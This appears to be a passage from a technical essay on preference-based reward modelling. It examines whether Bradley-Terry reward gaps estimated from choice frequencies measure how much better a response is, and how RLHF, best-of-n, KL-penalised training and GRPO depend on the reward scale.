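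Some datasets meet this condition because of how the developer built them. Suppose one model writes all the winning responses and another independently writes all the losing ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that the comparisons then fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and that a response's reward is the logarithm of the first model's probability of writing it divided by the second's. If the first model is six times as likely as the second to write an answer, that answer gets a reward of log 6, or about 1.79. The gaps between these rewards are cardinal, but they measure how easily one could tell the two models apart, not anyone's opinion of the answers.

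### Which of two gaps is larger

The logistic curve is a convention, and its use needs some justification if conclusions about gaps depend on it. Some of them do not. Let $F$ be any strictly increasing function that is the same for every comparison, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two gaps. Then

$$F(g_1)>F(g_2)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad g_1>g_2.$$

The pair with the higher choice frequency always has the larger reward gap. (Debreu's condition solves the converse problem of when such gaps exist.) In the example, the choice frequency is 90% for the lower step and 75% for the upper one, so the lower gap is larger. The statement "the second step is smaller" is therefore meaningful, and true here, even if the shape of the link function is unknown.

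The table compares three link functions. The Cauchy distribution, in the last row, resembles the normal but produces extreme errors much more often.

| Link function | Lower gap (90%) | Upper gap (75%) | Ratio | Predicted frequency of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 96.4% |
| Normal | 1.28 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 97.5% |
| Cauchy | 3.08 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 92.3% |

All three links make the lower gap larger, but by different amounts. Gap sizes can't be compared across rows because each link has its own unit, but the ratios between gaps can be. The claim that the second improvement is worth exactly half as much as the first depends on the logistic curve.

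The order and the ratio both describe differences in reward. In the strength form of the Bradley-Terry model, A, B and C have strengths proportional to 1, 9 and 27, so the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B.

Asking people to compare A with C directly would help distinguish the links, as the last column of the table shows. The logistic link predicts that people will prefer A 96.4% of the time, and the normal link predicts 97.5%. With 1,000 judgments of that pair, the two predictions are about two standard errors apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require about 2,200 judgments, even if the 90% and 75% were known exactly. Ruling out the Cauchy link would require only about 200.

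*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, a 2025 paper on optimising designs by asking people to compare them, treats the choice between logistic and normal noise as unimportant because one can set the scale of one model so that the two curves nearly coincide. That seems right for moderate preferences, but the curves separate when one response nearly always wins. The reward gap for a 99.9% preference is 6.3 times the gap for a 75% preference under the logistic link, but 4.6 times under the normal link.

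Developers rarely have the repeated judgments required for such a test. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people compare their answers. The Arena data they cite cover 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model was compared more than 26,000 times on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Even under the Bradley-Terry model, estimating a separate score for each of $N$ items from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

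Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a reward model trained on binary choices can estimate the strength of a preference only by generalising between comparisons. The model can therefore learn at most what unlimited data would identify. Even if the assumptions about noise are correct, a fitted reward gap may be wrong because the network has pooled pairs that people would judge quite differently.

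### Identifying the link from the data

With enough different responses, comparisons can identify the ratio of two gaps without assuming a shape for the link. If people choose a response M over A exactly as often as they choose B over M, then M splits the lower gap, between A and B, into two equal halves. If both frequencies are 75%, each half is the same size as the upper gap, so the lower gap is twice the upper one. If they are above 75%, the lower gap is more than twice as large. The logistic link predicts 75% here, the normal link 73.9% and the Cauchy link 81.7%.

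Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that choice frequencies can fix all the rewards up to one common unit and a free constant for each prompt, even when the link function that turns reward gaps into choice frequencies is unknown. The proof assumes that this function is the same for every prompt and pair. It also requires sets of three responses to the same prompt in which every pair can be compared. The reward gaps in these sets must cover the whole range of possible values, including very small ones.

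To see why, suppose two sets of rewards, each with its own link, predict the same choice frequencies everywhere. Pairs with the same frequency have the same gap in either set, and a higher frequency means a larger gap in both. So there must be an increasing function $m$ that converts any gap $t$ in one set into the corresponding gap $m(t)$ in the other. Now take three responses whose successive gaps are $u$ and $v$ in the first set. The gap between the lowest and the highest is $u+v$ in that set, so it is $m(u+v)$ in the other. But gaps add up in the other set too, so it is also $m(u)+m(v)$. Therefore

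$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting $v=u$ gives $m(2u)=2m(u)$, and adding further copies of $u$ gives $m(nu)=n\,m(u)$ for every whole number $n$. The same reasoning works for fractions, because $n$ steps of size $u/n$ make up one step of size $u$. So $m(t)$ is proportional to $t$ at all rational multiples of any starting gap. An increasing function that matches a straight line at all of those points must also match it between them, so $m(t)=at$ for some positive $a$. The two sets of rewards therefore differ only in their unit and in the constants that cancel from every gap.

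The proof needs at least three responses to a prompt. With two, there are no sums of gaps to compare, and it follows only that reversing a pair reverses the sign of its gap. Three responses are still not enough to fix the ratio of the gaps. Given frequencies of 90%, 75% and 96.4% for A, B and C, an increasing link can fit any lower gap that is larger than the upper one, whether it is 1% larger or a hundred times as large. As more responses fill in the space between them, the range of possible ratios shrinks. Debreu's solvability condition serves a similar purpose in his theorem because it guarantees further alternatives to compare.

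Kallus's theorem does not require anyone to judge the same pair twice, because it concerns the distribution that the comparisons come from. Researchers could in principle estimate the link from a large dataset with one judgment per pair by pooling pairs with similar predicted gaps. Kallus develops three methods for training a language model in this way and tests them on a small Qwen3 model with 5,000 prompts. He generated two responses to each prompt and used another reward model's scores to simulate the choices between them, with links that departed from the logistic curve by varying amounts. When the link was logistic, his methods did about as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons and assumes a logistic link. As the link moved away from the logistic curve, DPO's results worsened more than those of his methods. He describes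 the experiment as small and suitable only for a qualitative reading. Because the choices were simulated, it also provides no evidence about which link describes real people's choices.

### Noise that differs between comparisons

All of these results, like Debreu's theorem, assume that one link function applies to every comparison. If the noise comes from annotators' personal biases, as Sun and colleagues suppose, this assumption means that annotators vary as much about two poems as about two answers to a sum. If that is false, the Bradley-Terry model can represent a pair on which opinions vary widely only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

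One way to relax the assumption is to let the noise vary from prompt to prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the model

$$P(B\succ A)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{q}\right),$$

where $q$ is a positive noise scale that depends on the prompt. Multiplying $q$ and all the rewards for a prompt by the same number changes no prediction, so comparisons identify only the ratio of gap to noise. Within one prompt, every gap has the same divisor, and it remains meaningful to call one gap twice another. Between prompts, even the order of gaps is lost. A 90% preference on a clear question with $q=1$ corresponds to a gap of 2.20, while a 75% preference on a vague question with $q=3$ corresponds to a gap of 3.30.

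Most prompts in the datasets that Khorasani and colleagues use come with only one pair of responses, which is not enough to identify a prompt's noise scale. They therefore train a network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, using labellers' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winner, and restrict its output to between one half and two. They do not claim the result equals the true noise in people's judgments, since it may also reflect the difficulty of the task or errors in the models they used to estimate it.

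The noise may instead belong to individual responses. Most people might agree about a plain answer and disagree about a joke. Fang and colleagues give each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, with normal noise, so that

$$P(B\succ A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the rewards or the common unit of the rewards and standard deviations. With only a few responses, more than that remains open. Let A, B and C have mean rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.68, 0.39 and 2.94, so that C is the best response on average but also the most divisive. People then choose B over A 90% of the time and C over B 75% of the time, as before, although the upper gap is now twice the lower one.

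No single increasing link can fit these frequencies, because people choose C over A only 84% of the time. Under any such link, C's lead over A is the sum of B's lead over A and C's lead over B, so C should beat A more often than B does, and therefore more than 90% of the time.

If a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry model anyway, the result would depend on which pairs people had compared. According to Pukdee and colleagues, fitting the model to unlimited data finds the Bradley-Terry frequencies closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. The table shows the result for three ways of collecting the data.

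| Pairs that people compare | Fitted lower gap | Fitted upper gap |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, and B with C | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| All three, equally often | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| B with C, and A with C | 0.56 | 1.10 |

The people and the responses are the same in every row. The second step looks smaller in the first two rows and larger in the last. The fit in the last row has the correct order only by luck, since the developer would have no reason to choose those pairs over the others.

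If people instead chose C over A 97.5% of the time, the three frequencies would limit the upper gap to between 0.28 and 0.82 times the lower one, a much narrower range, under the normal model with separate noise for each response. Comparing every pair within a set of responses can therefore support a claim about which gap is larger, even when some responses are more divisive than others.

Fang and colleagues remove the remaining ambiguity by adding two yes-or-no judgments about each response, on whether it reaches a lower and a higher standard of quality. If the thresholds are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores corresponding to the shares of judgments in which the response passes each one, then

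$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

A response that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has normal scores of about 1 and 0. Its mean therefore lies at the higher threshold, and its standard deviation is about the distance between the two. In the experiments, existing reward models and language models acting as judges provided the threshold labels, so the scale is only as good as those labels.

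Finally, if every pair has its own noise scale, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 can reproduce all the frequencies in the original example, including the 96.4% that the logistic link predicts for C over A.

| Comparison | Choice frequency | Gap with constant noise | Alternative gap | Noise scale for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.46 |
| C over B | 75% | 1.10 | 2 | 1.82 |
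| C over A | 96.4% | 3.30 | 3 | 0.91 |

With constant noise, the second step is half the size of the first. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and noise that varies between pairs, it is twice the size, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two accounts. The comparisons identify only the order of the responses, because for any rewards in the right order, dividing each gap by $F^{-1}(P)$ gives a noise scale that reproduces the observed frequency $P$.

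Kallus reaches the same conclusion from the slightly weaker assumption that the errors in each comparison have a median of zero, whatever their distribution otherwise. Two sets of rewards then fit equally well if they rank every pair the same way. He notes an exception for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the reward is $w_1$ times accuracy plus $w_2$ times brevity. We can then work out the ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ from how much brevity people will give up for a little more accuracy, much as Hicks and Allen worked with rates of substitution. That ratio fixes the reward up to its unit, but only because the formula already assumes that equal steps in accuracy are equally valuable. Replacing the weighted sum with its exponential would not change any majority preference. A neural network can represent either version, so the exception doesn't apply to neural reward models.

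Even the order depends on an assumption about errors. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 1 to 60% of people and −4 to the other 40%. B wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average value is −1. *Time will tell* makes the general point that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without some assumption about the distribution of the noise.

Comparisons can refute the assumption that noise is constant, as the 84% figure does, but they can't confirm it, because noise that varies from pair to pair can produce any pattern that constant noise can. Anyone who reads a 90% preference as a larger improvement than a 75% preference therefore needs evidence from outside the comparisons about what makes people disagree, especially whether they disagree less when more is at stake.

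## Whether choice frequency measures how much better a response is

A reward gap estimated from choice frequencies measures how reliably people choose one response over another. Treating it as a measure of how much better that response is requires assuming that people's labels express real preferences, that a reward model trained on those labels learns how often people would choose each response, that a single set of rewards can describe many people's choices, and that people choose a response more reliably the better it is. Critics have challenged all four assumptions, but the last matters most, because without it even perfect knowledge of choice frequencies would not show how much better a response is.

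### Reliability and importance

It is somewhat plausible that choice frequency reflects how much better a response is, because people often pick the worse of two answers when they are nearly equal in quality but seldom when one is good and the other is terrible.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum give two cases against using choice frequency to measure how much better a response is. In one, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large, even though correcting the medical advice matters far more.

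The model can assign different reward gaps to preferences that are both "nearly 100%", but choice data can't show that one gap is vastly larger than another. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 99.99% preference to a gap of 9.2. If labellers make a mistake once in a hundred comparisons over spelling and once in ten thousand over medical advice, the medical gap is twice as large. For it to be a hundred times as large, the odds of choosing the correct advice would have to be about $10^{200}$ to one, and no dataset could reveal odds like that.

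Choice frequencies could also give the larger reward gap to the less important difference. Anyone can see a spelling mistake, but recognising dangerous medical advice takes some knowledge. Suppose labellers choose the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time and the accurate medical answer only 80% of the time. The reward gaps are then 4.6 and 1.4. If the reference policy gives the two answers in each pair equal probability and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the training formula makes the model give each answer as often as labellers chose it, so the model would make the spelling mistake 1% of the time and give the dangerous advice 20% of the time.

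Choice frequency is a more convincing measure of how much better a response is when pairs differ in the same respect. If labellers compare a flawless proof with proofs containing one, two or three similar errors, they will probably miss the difference less often when there are more errors. Choice frequencies could then show which improvements are larger. But RLHF normally applies one penalty weight to all prompts, so it also trades off differences in spelling against differences in medical accuracy.

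### What the impossibility theorem proves

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that comparisons can leave a developer unable to choose between two language models. They assume that the developer's preferences over whole models satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with prompts taking the place of chance events. A model's value is then a sum over prompts of the expected reward of its responses. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response the developer prefers. According to the theorem, no algorithm using only such data can return the most preferred model for every set of available models and every possible preference.

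The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the poetic one at 1, while another, who runs a poetry website, values them at 1 and 100. Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce the same labels. The first developer needs model A and the second needs model B, but an algorithm that receives the same data must return the same model, so it fails one of them.

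The argument requires a trade-off between the two prompts, because a model that gave the better answer to both would suit both developers. Such trade-offs seem to occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began.

The proof also assumes that labels contain no noise and that a developer may weigh the prompts in any way, so it doesn't apply to repeated noisy labels. Suppose one developer's reward gaps are 3 on the medical question and 1 on the poem, and the other's are the reverse. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first developer chooses the better medical answer 95% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. The second developer's percentages are reversed, so an algorithm can tell the two apart from their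 repeated labels.

Another of Whitfill and Slocum's theorems shows that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models exactly when they differ only by a single positive factor for all prompts and a constant for each prompt, so it would be enough to identify the rewards up to those differences. Repeated Bradley-Terry labels would do so if the amount of noise were the same for every prompt, but not if it can differ. For example, with noise scales of 1/3 on the medical question and 3 on the poem, the second developer would produce the same 95% and 73% as the first. For noisy labels, then, the case against using frequencies depends on the spelling and medical examples, which suggest that noise does vary between prompts, and the theorem does not strengthen that case.

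### One label per pair

Even if reliability did track importance, a developer would still have to estimate how reliable people's choices are. With one label per pair, this requires generalising from similar pairs. Suppose 100 prompts each have one answer with a caveat and one without, and labellers, judging each pair once, choose the answer with the caveat in 80 cases. A reward model that cannot distinguish the pairs assigns each a gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4.

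That gap is right if people would choose the caveat 80% of the time in every pair. But everyone might want the caveat on 80 of the prompts and nobody on the other 20. A more flexible model might detect this difference and fit all 100 labels correctly. Its gaps could then keep growing, because the usual loss treats the chosen response in every pair as certain to be preferred, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out.

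A dataset is separable when some setting of a model's weights gets every label right. In a linear reward model, doubling those weights doubles every gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, which always reduces the loss. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that data are separable whenever the feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples.

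*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that if training continues, a linear model's weights grow without limit but the ratios between them converge. This happens under gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The ratios approach those of the weights that, for a given overall size, make the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible. The unit of reward therefore depends on when training stops, and the ratios of the gaps depend on the features. For example, if the spelling pair and the medical pair have no features in common, their gaps end up equal, however sure the labellers were. Using a different training algorithm, such as the widely used Adam, can also change the ratios.

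Developers can keep the gaps finite by penalising large ones. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a KL penalty that has this effect. A simpler penalty shows what such methods do to the scale. Suppose $n$ similar pairs share a gap $g$, all $n$ labels favour the same kind of response, and the developer adds $\lambda g^2/2$ to the total loss. The best gap satisfies

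$$n\,\sigma(-g)=\lambda g.$$

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Gap with one label | Gap with ten unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

Weakening the penalty makes both gaps larger and reduces the ratio between them from about 2.1 to about 1.6. A developer could compensate for a change of unit by adjusting $\beta$, but not for a change in the ratio. The labels are unanimous in every cell, so the gaps in the right-hand column are larger only because there is more data about that kind of response.

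Results on real data suggest that fitted reward gaps can greatly overstate how reliably a model picks the better response. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on a common set of pairs, using another reward model's judgments as the correct labels. The average reward gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 8.8 means that people choose the better response 99.98% of the time, but the trained models picked the correct response in only 74% to 82% of the test pairs.

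Kaufmann and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models learn something about preference strength. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Using a single reward function also forces the gaps between responses' rewards to add up consistently, and neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar responses, so the model can combine information from pairs that have only one label each. They acknowledge that a proper scoring rule may not be enough when every pair is unique and has only one label, so the argument relies on the network's tendency to score similar responses similarly.

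They support it with simulations in which they know the true utilities. With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the sizes of the predicted and true gaps were clearly positively correlated, although *ResponseRank*, which also uses signals of preference strength, did better. This is good evidence that a network can recover some information about gaps from single labels. But in the noisy simulations, larger utility gaps made choices more reliable by construction, so the results cannot show that people behave this way.

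Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, a suitable neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones. The proof requires the true reward to be a sufficiently smooth function of the features, and the guaranteed rate of improvement falls sharply as the number of features grows. With $d$ features and a combined measure of smoothness and regularity $s$, their bound on the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $s=2$, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data with 10 features, and more than $10^{15}$ times as much with 100. Real networks may learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem gives little assurance that reward gaps learned from datasets of ordinary size are accurate.

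### Many people, one reward

Most preference datasets pool labels from many people. A pooled frequency of 75% could mean that each person mildly prefers A and chooses it three times in four, or that three-quarters of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The usual theory allows both. If the noise comes only from annotators' personal biases, as Sun and colleagues assume, each annotator's answer is fixed and the frequency measures the size of the majority.

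Pooling can reverse the order of two responses even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe such a case. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer a joking answer to a plain one, with a gap of 1, while 30% strongly prefer the plain answer, with a gap of 5. On average the plain answer is better by

$$0.3\times5-0.7\times1=0.8.$$

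The pooled probability that someone chooses the joke is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-5)\approx0.514,$$

so the reward model puts the joke ahead by about 0.06. If the minority's gap rises from 5 to 50, the plain answer's average advantage grows from 0.8 to 14.3, but the joke's lead in the reward model only shrinks to 0.05. The minority was already choosing the plain answer more than 99% of the time, so it had almost no room to express a stronger preference.

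More generally, Aouad and colleagues show that when features are normally distributed, the pooled fit is a weighted average of individual utilities. A person's weight depends on $p(1-p)$, averaged over pairs, where $p$ is the probability that they choose a given response. The people who are most certain therefore have the least influence on the fit, since $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 on a pair where someone is undecided to about 0.01 where they are 99% sure.

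If people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the response most people choose is also better on average, and Aouad and colleagues propose a training method that uses this fact. The method also helped in a simulation that did not assume symmetry, in which personas modelled on real people made the choices. Its ranking differed from the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard reward modelling.

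Even when the strengths of people's preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, the fitted gap can differ from that average. If everyone prefers A to B by 2, people choose A 88% of the time. If half of them prefer A by 4 and the other half are indifferent, the average is still 2, but people choose A only 74% of the time and the fitted gap is about 1.1.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $e^{c(u(x)-u(y))}$, with the same $c$ for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many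 possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}.$$

If the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number. For large $c$, the distortion can be about $c$ or more, roughly twice the best possible guarantee.

| $c$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift |
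|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss increases as people's choices become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about the strength of a preference.

No method can do better, as an example with $c=5$ and a large set of responses shows. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With groups of these sizes, the minority's strong preference cancels out the majority's slight one, so the special response wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also win half their comparisons with each other. Every comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, and no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average utility is about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the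 others, a ratio of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues attribute the loss to diminishing returns in the logistic curve, meaning that choice probability rises more and more slowly as utility gaps grow. This is not evidence about whether utility itself has diminishing returns.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. Let $c=10$, and suppose nearly everyone values an excellent answer at 1, a plain answer at 0.1 and a joke at 0, but two people in ten thousand value the joke at 1 and the other answers at 0. Because of those two people, the joke beats the excellent answer slightly more often than the plain answer does, though both nearly always lose to it. If the dataset contains tens of thousands of comparisons with the excellent answer for each direct comparison of the joke with the plain answer, the fitted reward model ranks the joke above the plain answer. Suppose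 also that the reference policy almost never produces the excellent answer and divides its probability between the plain answer and the joke. Training then shifts the model towards the joke, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of the plain answer's. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $c$ in constructions of this kind. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the distortion has no upper limit even when $c$ is fixed.

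An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit on drift. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other permitted policy. It does this without converting choice frequencies into rewards.

These are worst cases, and they come from pooling different people's judgments. Gölz and colleagues note that enough judgments from a single person would let a developer choose that person's best response. Losses can also be small when people disagree less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that can give different responses to users in different, possibly overlapping groups. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served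 group was 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. The paper also proves that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members have the same favourite response and the policy is free to choose it.

All these results assume that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same $c$. A person who chooses A 99% of the time might have a stronger preference than someone who chooses it 75% of the time, or might just be more careful. More labels from each person would show how consistently they choose, but not whether the difference comes from preference or care.

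### When no single reward fits

Disagreement between people can also produce frequencies that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards could generate. Pukdee and colleagues tested their result that, in such cases, fitting the model gives the closest frequencies it allows. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry frequencies so that no rewards could reproduce them, without changing the best-fitting rewards. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the fitted rewards, measured against that best fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the unaltered frequencies it fell to 2.8. Reward estimates can therefore be stable while predictions of how often people choose each response remain wrong.

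*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent people's preferences, the fitted gaps always depend on which pairs were compared, as they did in the earlier example. If a developer collects new comparisons of responses from a partly trained language model, the reward gap between two old responses may therefore change even if nobody's opinion of them has changed.

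*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference when its rewards are restricted to weighted sums of features. Suppose 70% of people like formal answers and care even more about accuracy, while the other 30% dislike formality and are indifferent to accuracy. Answers A, B and C have formality levels of 2, 1 and 0. A and B are equally accurate, and C is less accurate. The majority ranks them A, B, C, and the minority C, B, A. Each comparison therefore splits 70 to 30, and the best fit gives 0.58 points for each level of formality and nothing for accuracy. Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the fit. If the copy of C is slightly less formal and slightly more accurate, everyone prefers it to C, but the reward model ranks it lower. The paper notes that this reversal doesn't happen when the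 model can assign any reward to any response.

A perfect fit also doesn't show that reward gaps measure differences in quality. If one process writes the winning responses and an independent process writes the losing ones, the data always fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can choose these processes to produce any desired set of rewards. In one experiment, they created one dataset from a set of scores for 16 items and another from evenly spaced scores that kept the items in the same order. The choice frequencies in both datasets fit the model exactly but imply different reward gaps.

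Many real datasets don't have this structure. If someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating this dependence as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, though choice frequencies can still fit the model when the responses are dependent. Independence is also difficult to test in data as complex as text.

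### Labels without a stable preference

Some labels may not express a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion only when asked. The paper looks for the same behaviour in PRISM, whose participants scored responses from 1 to 100. One participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

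When the same PRISM participant rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs, although the prompts in those pairs were less alike. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and a 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

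Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that 57% involved no real preference, usually because the content was too bland to have an opinion about. In another 32%, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. The cases were few and selected for inconsistency, so we can't infer from these percentages how common such labels are. The cases also involved numerical ratings, and people may be more consistent when they only pick the better of two responses.

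One reply is that statistical models of choice already allow for inconsistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they may have a real but weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Random answers are different because they shrink the fitted reward gaps between responses. Suppose people with an opinion choose A 90% of the time, but 30% of the labels are coin tosses. The observed frequency is then 78%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Even if everyone with an opinion chose A, the frequency would be only 85% and the gap 1.7. Two equal improvements can therefore have different reward gaps if more people have an opinion about one of them.

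Adding more random labels to the noise model could correct for this if the errors were balanced, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear whether this brings the verdicts closer to the truth, since a careful annotator with an unusual view would also be consistent. In pairwise comparisons, a similar bias could create a reward gap where nobody has a preference. For example, if labellers without an opinion tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

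## Which training and selection methods depend on the scale

An unreliable gap between two rewards can do more harm in some methods than in others, because some use only the order of the rewards while others use the exact size of every gap. We can sort the methods by asking which changes to the rewards would leave their output the same.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. A reward model scores the worst response 0, the middle one 1 and the best one 3. If we compress the scores by counting each point above 1 as a quarter of a point, they become 0, 1 and 1.5. The order stays the same, but the upper gap goes from twice the lower gap to half of it.

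### Best-of-n sampling and KL-penalised training

Best-of-4 sampling returns the best response unless all four draws miss it, which happens with probability $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%. It therefore returns the best response 80% of the time with either set of scores. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for the probability of returning a response $y$ when no two responses have the same score:

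$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores lower. Applying an increasing transformation to the reward changes neither probability, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt.

Training with a KL penalty depends on the size of every gap between scores. With $\beta=1$, the original scores multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the trained model gives the best response 84% of the time. The compressed scores multiply them by 1, 2.7 and 4.5, which lowers that share to 55%. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt is the only change that leaves the result the same.

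A developer can instead set a limit on the average KL divergence and maximize the average reward within it. The solution has the same exponential form, with $\beta$ set so that the average divergence equals the limit. Doubling every reward then doubles $\beta$ and leaves the policy unchanged, so the unit of reward no longer matters, as Kallus points out.

The curvature still matters. With the original scores and $\beta=1$, the KL divergence is 0.57. If the developer keeps that divergence as the limit but uses the compressed scores, $\beta$ falls to about 0.34, and the worst, middle and best responses get probabilities of 1%, 18% and 81% instead of 4%, 11% and 84%. No choice of $\beta$ can make the two results equal, because the original scores always change the log odds of best against middle twice as much as those of middle against worst, while the compressed scores change them half as much.

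Because the limit applies to the average over prompts, the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt. If the reward gaps doubled on poetry prompts but not on medical ones, the trained model would drift further on poetry and less on medicine. With a fixed budget, the result therefore does not depend on the reward's overall scale, but it still depends on the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts.

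### Group standardisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and the training program turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling a group's rewards does not change the advantages.

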